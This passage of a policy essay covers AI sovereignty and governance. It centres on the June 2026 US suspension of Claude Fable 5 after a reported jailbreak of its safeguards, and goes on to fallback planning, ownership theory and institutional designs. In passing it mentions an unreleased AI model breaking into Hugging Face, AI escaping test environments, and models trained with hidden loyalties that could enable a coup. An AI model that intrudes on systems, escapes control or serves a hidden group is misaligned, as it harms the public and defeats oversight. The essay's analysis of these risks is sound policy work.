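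| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | – | – | 9 days to the police, 11 to the public |
| Grok, company's restrictions | 4 days at most | 7 to 11 days to the first restriction | Incomplete weeks later | Public from the start |
| Grok, Indonesia's block | 4 days at most | 8 to 12 days | Indonesian users only | Public from the start |
| Italy and DeepSeek | 8 days from release to first question | 2 days | Hosted service only, weights still available | Immediate |
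| Any model with published weights | Varies | Varies | Never complete | Varies |

Detection takes the longest when a model misbehaves out of public view. In the Philadelphia case, detection took about 180,000 times as long as OpenAI needs to halt a research job. When everyone can see the harm, as with Grok, deciding what to do takes the longest. Stopping the system takes the longest only when its weights have been published.

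The single company's clearest advantage is thus in the stage that was already shortest. It can also search its logs better than any outsider and decide within minutes, but in 2026 it did so quickly only when it had prepared or had a strong reason to. A state gains little speed by owning a model if no one reads the logs. A law that lets one authority act on a hosted model within days, as Italy's did, can save a good deal of time for less money. The US government used its power over a hosted model in June 2026, when its order to Anthropic cut off users who had done nothing wrong.

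## Losing access: the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the case for fallbacks

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off existing users of Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic complied with the order by switching the model off for all customers worldwide.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

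| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | Officials telephone Anthropic about a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export control directive |
| June 12, late evening | Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets a limited group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
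| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Everyone else lost access too because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

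The exact hour of the shutdown is uncertain. FreeAcademy's *Claude Fable 5 Suspended*, a weak source, puts it at about 00:50 UTC on June 13, three and a half hours after the directive arrived. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) had reported the shutdown by 12:25 am Eastern, so it came at most seven hours after the directive.

The controls lasted 18 days. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer than Anthropic's direct customers, because Anthropic could only promise to restore those services as quickly as possible.

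### Why the government acted, and why Anthropic objected

The government's reasons are known mostly from unnamed officials. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. According to the administration's account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Officials also complained that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously. They had made clear that this release would be the first test of the June 2 executive order, which set up voluntary government vetting of the most powerful models.

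A source close to Anthropic disputed this account, telling Fox Business that the first call gave no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was hard to reach that day. Outsiders can't settle these disputes about the calls, but the technical disagreement is easier to judge because Anthropic published its test results.

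In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight other models that Anthropic tested on writing the exploit code succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

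Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted it back on sale, so these results deserve some suspicion. But Anthropic named competitors' models that the government could have tested itself, and the government has published nothing that contradicts the results. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. Officials may still have known of something worse than what was in the report Anthropic saw. As of June 12, they had given the company only verbal evidence.

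Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. Probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all releases. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the process to be set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

Some observers thought Anthropic had brought this on itself, since it had earlier described Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company calls its product a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Others suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Kahn recounts that President Trump responded to the company's February dispute with the Pentagon by telling federal agencies to stop using its models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic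 a supply chain risk.

That history gives foreign customers a reason to check how well a supplier gets along with its own government, which most had probably never considered. It doesn't prove a motive for the June order.

### The new safeguard and its cost

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

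The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has not published a figure for this, so outsiders can't tell how much useful work the fix prevents. The extra blocking happens because Anthropic sets its classifiers to refuse some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier reaches only this harmless margin. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Fable 5 already had the widest margin of any Anthropic release, and users had complained about it before the order.

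If Anthropic's tests are right, every Fable 5 user now gets more false alarms so that the model refuses something Haiku 4.5 can do. In that case, the security benefit is too small to justify the extra false alarms, though the change may have been worthwhile for Anthropic, which got its product back.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports further conditions in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company fails to meet its commitments.

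With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has also begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, because companies and governments have no agreed standard for when to act. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
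- how easily someone can find out about it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first criterion. A scale like this could have shortened the June dispute, but companies that sell or host the models are writing it, and they would benefit from low scores. A government that adopted the scale would need its own staff to score findings.

### A working brake

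One reading of the episode is that it proves hosted models can be shut off quickly in an emergency. Within about three and a half days of release, Amazon's researchers had found the problem, the government had heard of it and the models were off. No government could have done this to a model with published weights.

The suspension could have made people safer, though, only if the danger was real and switching off Fable 5 removed it. The published tests are evidence against both. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, and copies of Kimi K2.7 kept running wherever people had downloaded them. The order therefore stopped the model with the stronger safeguards but didn't affect an open-weight model that no one could monitor.

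The directive was also an odd way to stop a dangerous hacking tool, because its terms still let every American use it. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. If the company had been able to block only non-Americans, the ban would still have locked out its foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to fix the safeguards.

Officials can reasonably defend suspending access on the first evening. Anthropic itself had said publicly how dangerous the underlying model was, and waiting for proof often means acting too late. This justifies a halt of a few days while experts examine the evidence, but it is a much weaker justification for 18 days. Anthropic had pointed out on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and government testers could soon have checked that. Officials could impose the suspension quickly, but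 lifting it was slow because nobody had set a deadline for a review or named an independent body to carry one out.

### A single point of failure

Users outside the United States had more reason to see a single point of failure. The parties to the talks were all American: Anthropic, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. In late June, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve Fable 5's return, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Users abroad could only wait. When the government allowed access to Mythos 5 again, US organisations got it back first. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to its international partners.

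Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) used the phrase "wake-up call" in reporting the reaction, and some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". How serious a threat the switch is depends on whether people abroad rely on a model they can't replace and how likely the government is to use the switch again.

There is some evidence that it will. One piece is Lutnick's reserved power. Another is that OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners in the same month at the government's request. OpenAI said this process should not become "the long-term default". Two leading American companies thus had their newest models restricted within weeks of each other, which is a risk for any government that uses one American model as the backup for another.

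A future order could also disrupt fewer people but be worse for foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If developers adopt such checks, Americans will keep their access next time. The government would then hear far fewer complaints from its own voters and companies, and have less reason to lift the order quickly.

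### What users actually lost

There is little evidence that the suspension caused serious harm. Axios reports that developers found automated work stopped mid-task and that companies rushed to replace Fable 5 with rival models, some of them cheaper Chinese ones. But Forrester's *Total Recall* calls substantial harm to businesses unlikely, because most had not yet built anything important on a three-day-old model. Gartner likewise judged the immediate impact limited. Both firms are paid by clients to analyse such risks, so neither has an obvious reason to play them down.

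Defenders using Mythos 5 probably had the most to lose. They went at least two weeks without a tool that Anthropic says is better at finding software flaws than any other model. No one has shown that an attacker took advantage of this.

A country with its own weaker model could have kept using it, but would hardly have needed to, because Opus 4.8 also stayed available and was far stronger than any national model. A national model also could not have replaced Fable 5 for the work that set it apart. In early testing that Anthropic publicised, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months.

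The value of a fallback therefore depends on how much an order covers.

| What users abroad lose | What still works | What a national model adds |
|---|---|---|
| One model, as in June 2026 | The same company's older models, and all its rivals | Almost nothing |
| One company's models | Rivals' hosted models, once users have switched | Little, except for local languages and confidential data |
| All American hosted models | European and Chinese hosted models, and open-weight models | Some protection, if its builders tested it on the tasks that matter |
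| All foreign hosted models and all new open-weight releases | Open-weight copies already in the country | Control over future versions |

The June order belongs in the top row, so it is weak evidence for building a national model, but it does show that the cases in the lower rows are possible. A government department that can write such a letter about one model can write one about five, and the technical steps for switching them off are much the same.

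### Suppliers of other kinds

The best-known earlier case of a lost service is that of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The United States sanctioned him in February 2025. In May, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that a sanctioned official had been disconnected after a process in which it was in contact with the court. Both statements can be true, since the court can keep its service while one person loses an account. It is unclear from the public statements who disconnected the official. Even if the court did so to protect the rest of its service, the sanctions still led to a loss of access.

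Khan could recover quickly because email is standardised across providers. AI models are harder to swap because instructions and automated workflows tuned to one model often work worse on another.

China could become an unreliable supplier too. On October 16, 2026, its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American order, by contrast, cut off hosted access.

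A ministry that pays a Chinese company to install a model in its own data centre may therefore be more exposed to the Chinese draft than an office worker who uses a Chinese chatbot online. The installed copy would probably keep running, but the next version might need a licence. This contradicts the usual advice about sovereignty, since officials normally consider the on-site system the safe one.

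The draft is more lenient toward open-weight models. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's article *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

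Even if the exemption survives, new releases could stop, because officials can still refuse a simplified licence. The cheapest precaution is to download each good open-weight model when it comes out, with its licence terms and documentation.

### Designing a fallback

A fallback has to match the work it protects, so a government should begin by listing what it uses AI for and how much harm each loss would do. That harm depends on how important the service is and how long people can go without it. An ambulance dispatcher can't wait ten minutes. Benefit payments also matter a great deal, but an interruption that begins the day after payday may do no harm for weeks.

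| Use (illustrative) | How long it can wait | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting emergency calls | Minutes | A local model already running, and staff who can do the job without it |
| Detecting intrusions in government networks | Hours | A second supplier that already has access and permissions |
| Checking benefit claims | Days | An open-weight model that staff can start from a prepared copy |
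| Drafting letters and summaries | Weeks | None |

The last row saves the most money. Officials will be uncomfortable writing "none" beside a popular service, but a fallback that covers everything will be too expensive to maintain and too complicated to test. For the top row, the staff may matter more than the model, and they lose their skill if they never practise.

The British government has struggled with the listing step. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* reports that a parliamentary committee asked ministers for an overall plan for technological sovereignty. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had argued against publishing a list of technologies that needed investment because it would reveal the country's weak points to its enemies. That is a fair reason to keep such a list secret, but it doesn't justify having no list at all.

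#### Two suppliers

Keeping two suppliers helps only if the same event is unlikely to stop both. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance every year of an 18-day interruption. If the interruptions are independent, a customer can expect both to be down together for about 13 minutes a year:

(0.1 × 18 ÷ 365)² × 365 days ≈ 0.009 days ≈ 13 minutes

If there is also a 2 percent chance each year that a single order stops both suppliers for 18 days, the expected overlap rises by 0.02 × 18 = 0.36 days a year, or almost nine hours. That is about 40 times the overlap caused by independent failures. A government can therefore gain more by choosing a second supplier under a different country's jurisdiction than by spending years making each supplier more reliable.

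The suspension shows how easily a customer can overcount its independent suppliers. Before June 12 a company could buy Fable 5 directly from the developer or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All four sources stopped because the order was addressed to the developer. A customer also needs to check whether two suppliers share anything else that could fail, such as a data centre or a login system.

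#### An open-weight model held ready

A foreign government cannot switch off a copy of an open-weight model on a machine in the country. Kimi K2.7's results in Anthropic's tests show that such a model can match the leading one on some tasks. The tests did not cover most other tasks, so staff need to try the model on their own work.

To have a fallback ready, the government needs a copy of the model, chips it can use at short notice, software that already runs the model, and connections to the databases that the main system uses. It also needs its own classifiers and monitoring. Without those safeguards, an emergency switch would replace a well-guarded model with an unguarded one when staff may be too busy to notice misuse.

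Britain is buying two parts of such a system. Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026), an article that an AI system drafted from official sources, describes the contracts announced on December 2. Arondite, a defence company, will receive £3.1 million to build a way for the armed forces to swap one supplier's model for another's without replacing the surrounding systems. Doubleword will receive £2 million to give the government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months.

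Together the contracts cost less than 1 percent of the price of Britain's planned AI supercomputer. They come much closer to what an official would have needed on the evening of June 12. But they last only 18 months, which is short for a fallback, and they would not help in an emergency that came after they ended.

#### Rehearsing the switch

Nobody knows whether a fallback works until people have used it. In the earlier insurance example, an unrehearsed fallback did not pay for itself.

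A good rehearsal moves real work to the second model for a day, without warning the staff, and records how long the move took, which tasks failed and how many answers got worse. Because automated work froze in June, the rehearsal could also test what happens when an agent loses its model hours into a task. Unless the system has saved the agent's progress in a form another model can read, someone has to start again or work out what the agent had already changed, and the latter is unpleasant if the agent was moving payments between accounts.

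Anthropic's fix includes a small example of a well-designed fallback. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 takes over automatically and the user is told. A government could arrange the same handover between two companies' models, which would test its fallback many times a day without a separate exercise.

### Whether countries need models of their own

The suspension strengthened the position of advocates for national models, particularly in Britain. That July, researchers told Parliament that the country could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). In *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, Saran (2026) concluded that Britain should fix its start-up funding and build a fuller technology stack.

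The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, recommended a more selective approach in a letter sent to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in July and made public on October 19. The council defines AI sovereignty as enough influence over the development and use of AI to meet the country's goals, capture economic and public value, and stay resilient under pressure (EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*). A country can meet that definition without building everything itself, and the council wants Britain to develop selected abilities at home while keeping trusted access to leading foreign models.

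According to *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026), the council's main requests were for the government to map the country's AI infrastructure, put one official in charge of coordinating investment decisions, and strengthen skills, research and access to data. It also asked the government to try out British models in public services, including healthcare and national security, and to set aside time on the national supercomputers for the trials. The council suggested that ministers consider an open-source British model proposed by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI.

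Most of this is sensible. The council insists that ministers decide "where dependence is acceptable", which amounts to ranking uses by harm. The trials are the most useful part because they would show whether a British model can do a hospital's work before anyone depends on it. The weak point is "trusted access", because trust between the two countries' institutions did not protect British users. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users still lost the model that evening along with everyone else.

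In October, the Turing Institute's new head, George Williamson, argued that Britain should not "depend solely on systems we can't inspect or control" and should have some AI that it can use without anyone's permission (Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). Williamson accepts that the institute can't match the budgets of the large laboratories and proposes smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups.

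The word "solely" makes the argument hard to dispute. But Williamson's examples of what is at risk are defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare, while the proposed models are for start-ups. A small model that helps a start-up write software might not keep a hospital running. The institute would have to show that the same model can do both, or admit that the programme is mainly industrial policy.

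Critics think this approach addresses the wrong problem. Ito (2026), in *Access not ownership key to AI sovereignty outside US*, argued while Fable 5 was still offline that advantage will come from being able to evaluate, select and combine many models rather than from owning one. Ito co-founded Sakana AI, a Japanese company that develops ways of combining models, so the conclusion suits the company's business. The argument also fits the events of June, when companies that could switch models easily presumably recovered fastest.

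Ito's argument holds as long as there are models left to choose from, and it covers the upper rows of the table of possible orders well. If the United States and China both restricted access at once, a country skilled at selecting models would have only the copies it had already downloaded. Those would include good open-weight models, so the country would not need to have trained one from scratch, but it would need people who know how to improve them. Building a modest national model is one way to train such people, and this may be the best reason to build one.

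The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* warns against using sovereignty as an excuse for avoiding frontier AI. A health service that gave up the best diagnostic model for fear of losing it would be without it every day, rather than for the 18 days that the Fable 5 suspension lasted. The World Economic Forum similarly considers managing the risks of dependence more effective than building every layer of the AI stack.

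These objections are convincing against a national model that replaces foreign ones, but much less so against one kept as a fallback. The danger is that a fallback model is funded in the months after a suspension, then loses its funding and staff when several years pass without another suspension.

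## Who builds, who checks and who can stop: institutional designs compared

Fallbacks, safety checks and emergency switches survive long periods without an emergency only if some institution has a lasting duty to fund and test them. Laws and contracts can assign these duties, but nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The system's owner usually decides what to do in cases nobody foresaw.

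### Ownership when a contract cannot specify quality

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private firm to do so, using prisons as their main example. If a contract could describe everything the government wanted, ownership would make no difference, because public and private managers would have to meet the same terms. But real contracts are incomplete. They cannot specify exactly when a guard may use force, for instance, so the prison's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

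In their theory, a manager can put effort into cutting costs or improving quality. Cuts usually lower quality a little without breaking the contract. A private owner can make them without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving, while the public bears the harm. To get paid for an improvement, the owner has to negotiate with the government, and the two split the gain. A public employee needs approval for both kinds of change, so the government can weigh the harm from a cut before agreeing to it. But the government can also replace the employee and keep part of the benefit of a good idea, which weakens the employee's incentive to come up with one.

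The private owner therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little, while the public employee does too little cost-cutting and too little improvement. Public ownership is clearly better when cost cuts do serious harm that a contract can't prevent, and either quality improvements matter little or public employees have good incentives to make them.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects compete. Suppose an AI developer who puts $e million of effort into making safety work cheaper saves $8√e million, and $i million of effort on improving safety is worth $8√i million to the public. Because of the square roots, each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The private owner keeps all the savings and half the value of the improvements, while the public employee gets a quarter of any net gain.

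The private owner then spends $16 million on finding $32 million of savings and $4 million on improvements worth $16 million. The public employee spends $1 million on improvements worth $8 million and does little to find savings. The table gives the total benefit to society minus the harm and the money spent.

| Assumption | Private owner ($ million) | Public owner ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar saved does 10 cents of harm | 24.8 | 12.7 |
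| Each dollar saved does 90 cents of harm | −0.8 | 7.1 |
| 90 cents of harm, but improvements are worth twice as much | 35.2 | 28.1 |

At the original value of improvements, public ownership does better once each dollar saved causes more than about 63 cents of harm. If improvements are worth twice as much, private ownership does better again, even when cuts are very harmful.

AI safety has both features. A developer that dropped its monitoring would save computing costs and leave much of the risk to outsiders, as Hugging Face discovered. Hart and colleagues also assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings, which is too optimistic for a technology that could cause a disaster. If harm were the only concern, the theory would favour state ownership. But better safety methods are also extremely valuable, and under the theory private owners have a stronger incentive to invent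 them.

Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and because innovation in weapons matters so much. They would keep the armed forces public, since a private owner of nuclear weapons could extort money from the country it was paid to defend. A government can also dismiss a general it suspects of treason, whereas it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before dismissing a private company, and by then it might be too late.

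Training a frontier model resembles weapons design to the extent that a government can test the result. The power to halt a dangerous model is closer to military command, so a government has good reason to want a share of it even if companies do all the training.

How well anyone can test a model therefore affects who should own it. Hart and colleagues treat regulation as another kind of incomplete contract. When a regulator can measure a danger, it can forbid the cost cuts that increase that danger, and private ownership loses its main drawback. Competition works for services that customers can judge, but it is a poor substitute for regulation here because customers can't tell whether a laboratory has secured its test environments, and the victims of an escape may not be customers.

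The theory's weakest assumption is that officials serve the public. Hart and colleagues relax it in two ways. Corrupt politicians privatise too much, because a private owner can expect larger profits than a replaceable public manager and can therefore pay a larger bribe. Politicians who reward supporters with public jobs privatise too little. National AI programmes are vulnerable to both problems because they hand out both contracts and jobs. The poor compliance record of American public utilities also suggests that public managers don't weigh harm as carefully as the theory assumes.

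### Concentrated power

Critics of private and of state-built AI both fear that a small group could control AI far stronger than anyone else's. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and officials, some of whom may refuse. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) warns that AI able to automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work could make a coup easier.

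Bostrom's paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any economically useful task as well as people. Several writers have proposed that the United States build it in a secret state programme like the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bomb. The public had little control over that project, even though the state owned it. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of it, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

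Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western countries merged their leading AI efforts. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, identifies several ways in which a merger would make a coup easier:

- the single project could keep its best systems to itself, because no rival would force it to sell them
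- fewer outside experts could detect a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition in the AI to serve one person or group
- the project and the US government would depend more closely on each other, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

A merger would also have benefits. Western laboratories would race each other less, and one well-funded project might be harder to steal from. But China might respond by merging its own efforts and trying harder to steal the model. A single project could promise to license its models widely and accept outside checks, but it could go back on those promises more easily than a company could ignore its competitors. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, but it stresses how uncertain this is.

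That conclusion is sensible given how much is unknown, and it also suggests that the number of independent developers matters more than whether they are public or private. A company could train a secret loyalty into its model too, and its rivals would be among the few able to find it. A national model that is behind the best models gives its government little power over anyone with access to a better one, though it could still help that government watch its own citizens.

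Competition can improve safety as well as weaken it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the Anthropic practices that had attracted them. He says those companies usually then became interested in the practices. This is a chief executive's account of his company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible, and a single national project would not have it.

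### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over who sets the limits when a government uses a private company's model. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused to drop these limits, which led to the federal ban on its models.

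Hart and colleagues illustrate a similar problem by imagining a private firm that runs American foreign policy. Whenever the government changed its mind about a country, it would have to persuade the firm to go along. A government that relies on a company's AI for defence is in a similar position.

The Pentagon had the better argument about legitimacy. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a democracy should not normally need a supplier's permission to do something legal. Anthropic had the better argument about reliability, because it knew how its model failed and the military had no independent way to check. The surveillance limit is the hardest to judge. Many legal limits on surveillance date from a time when someone had to read the records, so a lawful use of AI could go far beyond what legislators had in mind.

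Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of these uses but could not stop the Pentagon from buying another company's model. If the government had built its own model, there would have been no supplier to refuse. The possibility of refusal is therefore a fair argument for private AI, but it is a weak safeguard. A law banning the same uses would apply to every supplier and to any model the government built itself.

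### Whom people trust

In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 59 percent of US adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that distrust also extends to safety advocates from inside the industry.

Trust varies much more between countries. In another Pew survey that year, a median of 55 percent across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI, but 89 percent did in India and 22 percent in Greece. The median was 53 percent for trust in the European Union as a regulator, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. All these questions were about regulation, and people who trust their government to inspect a model may not trust it to build one.

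### Five designs

The designs below differ in who does each job. A country could combine them, for example by licensing private models and also paying for a small one of its own.

| Design | Builds | Pays | Checks | Can stop it | Answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private developer under law | A company | Investors and customers | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The company, or the government through a set procedure | The company |
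| State licensing | A company | Investors and customers, with some state support | The regulator, before public launch | The company or the regulator | The company |
| National developer | A public body or its contractor | Taxpayers | Whoever the state appoints, often the builder | The state, on its own servers | The state |
| Multinational consortium | A joint laboratory or contractors | Member governments and other investors | The members | The members, under rules in a treaty | The consortium, as far as the treaty allows |
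| Split authority | A provider | The organisations that use the model | The provider for the model, the user for each action | The provider halts the model, the user blocks an action | The provider for the model, the user for the action |

#### A private developer under law

In June 2026 Amodei argued for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. The November essay turned this into an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

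- companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents
- government agencies or licensed testers examine every frontier model, and the government can block its release, its training or its internal use
- embedded evaluators get roughly the access that employees have
- a speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement
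- the law also moderates how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit could take the form of a 60- to 90-day wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

The power over training and internal use is the most important addition to existing law. It would have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, whereas laws about released models did not. Amodei also wants a defined procedure for blocking a model, so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic lacked that protection in June. These measures would keep the private incentive to innovate while letting someone outside the company block a model. Amodei argues that voluntary promises can't achieve this, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

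David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that big laboratories can absorb fixed costs that would be ruinous for the many small custom models that businesses use. Fixed safety costs weigh more on small developers, but Amodei's outline concerns frontier models, so a threshold based on ability could exempt a company's invoice-reading model. The waiting period would also mostly affect the leading laboratories, which have the strongest models to use for research.

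If Congress set a higher threshold to satisfy Sacks, the rules would exempt more of the smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Safety advocates have long warned about these models, as VandeHei and Allen note.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race does benefit the leader, which is a reason to let legislators set the details, but the case for letting a government block dangerous training does not depend on who makes it.

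Anthropic's conduct only partly supports Amodei's sincerity. The company postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. But it waits only 14 days before letting a new model work on improving later ones, between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei suggests for everyone.

In practice, the tests may also not be good enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a June proposal by OpenAI described overriding state laws in much more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the system would need. It concluded that most of these do not exist yet. In its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), Anthropic likewise writes that it is more confident about some of its recommendations than others. A government that blocks models without reliable tests would repeat the dispute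 of June 2026, even if it documented its decisions better.

Slower progress in the United States could also help China, since the best Chinese models are only months behind. Amodei would respond with stricter controls on chips and stronger protection of model weights. Congress may not pass any of this soon. Democrats take control in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that they would need enough votes to override a presidential veto.

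#### State licensing of private models

China already requires something close to a licence. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register the service. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

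China's system requires a company to satisfy an outside body before launch, which California and the European Union do not. It costs the state little, since private investors pay for most of the models. It hasn't kept Chinese companies from building the world's best open-weight models, which weakens the common argument that prior approval would end innovation.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) observes that Chinese policy treats AI as a strategic industry, as infrastructure and as a channel for content. The regulator's licence mainly reflects concern about content, and the standard's list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". A model can pass by avoiding forbidden political topics and still be good at breaking into computers. The rules also exempt models that the Chinese public can't use, so they would not cover an accident during research.

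A democracy could copy the procedure but test for dangerous abilities instead. A later government could still use it against speech, because a company that needs approval for its next model has a strong reason not to offend the officials who grant it. Publishing the tests and letting companies appeal to a court would reduce this danger. The danger is smaller in Amodei's version because a company could release a model unless the government blocked it for a stated reason.

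#### A national developer

The best argument for building a national model is that the state doesn't need anyone's permission to use it. No supplier can withdraw the model, raise its price or veto a lawful use. Hart and colleagues' case for public armed forces applies at least to systems that a country could not safely lose. A state can also support languages that no company would find profitable.

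The drawbacks of state-built AI are the cost of a frontier model and the problem of a government judging its own work. The second problem led the United States to split up its Atomic Energy Commission. A separate body with the power to refuse approval would deal with much of it, but few national programmes have one.

Critics add that strong AI sovereignty weakens international cooperation on safety. Countries that treat their models as strategic assets will hide test results and accidents from one another, and each will hesitate to pause in case the others don't. Each additional country developing frontier models is also another government that must agree to a treaty and have its data centres inspected. Forethought worries, for similar reasons, that a merged Western project would push China to build faster.

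There is also evidence that sovereignty and cooperation can coexist. The United States and China have more control over their own AI than any other countries, and in September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Britain is paying for sovereign AI while its prime minister, Andy Burnham, calls for a global pact to keep AI under human control. These are small achievements. National experts may even help cooperation, since a government without any can't tell whether other countries are keeping a promise.

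The objection is therefore convincing for secret frontier programmes but weak for open or trailing ones. If anything, Apertus makes cooperation easier, because any government can inspect it.

#### A multinational consortium

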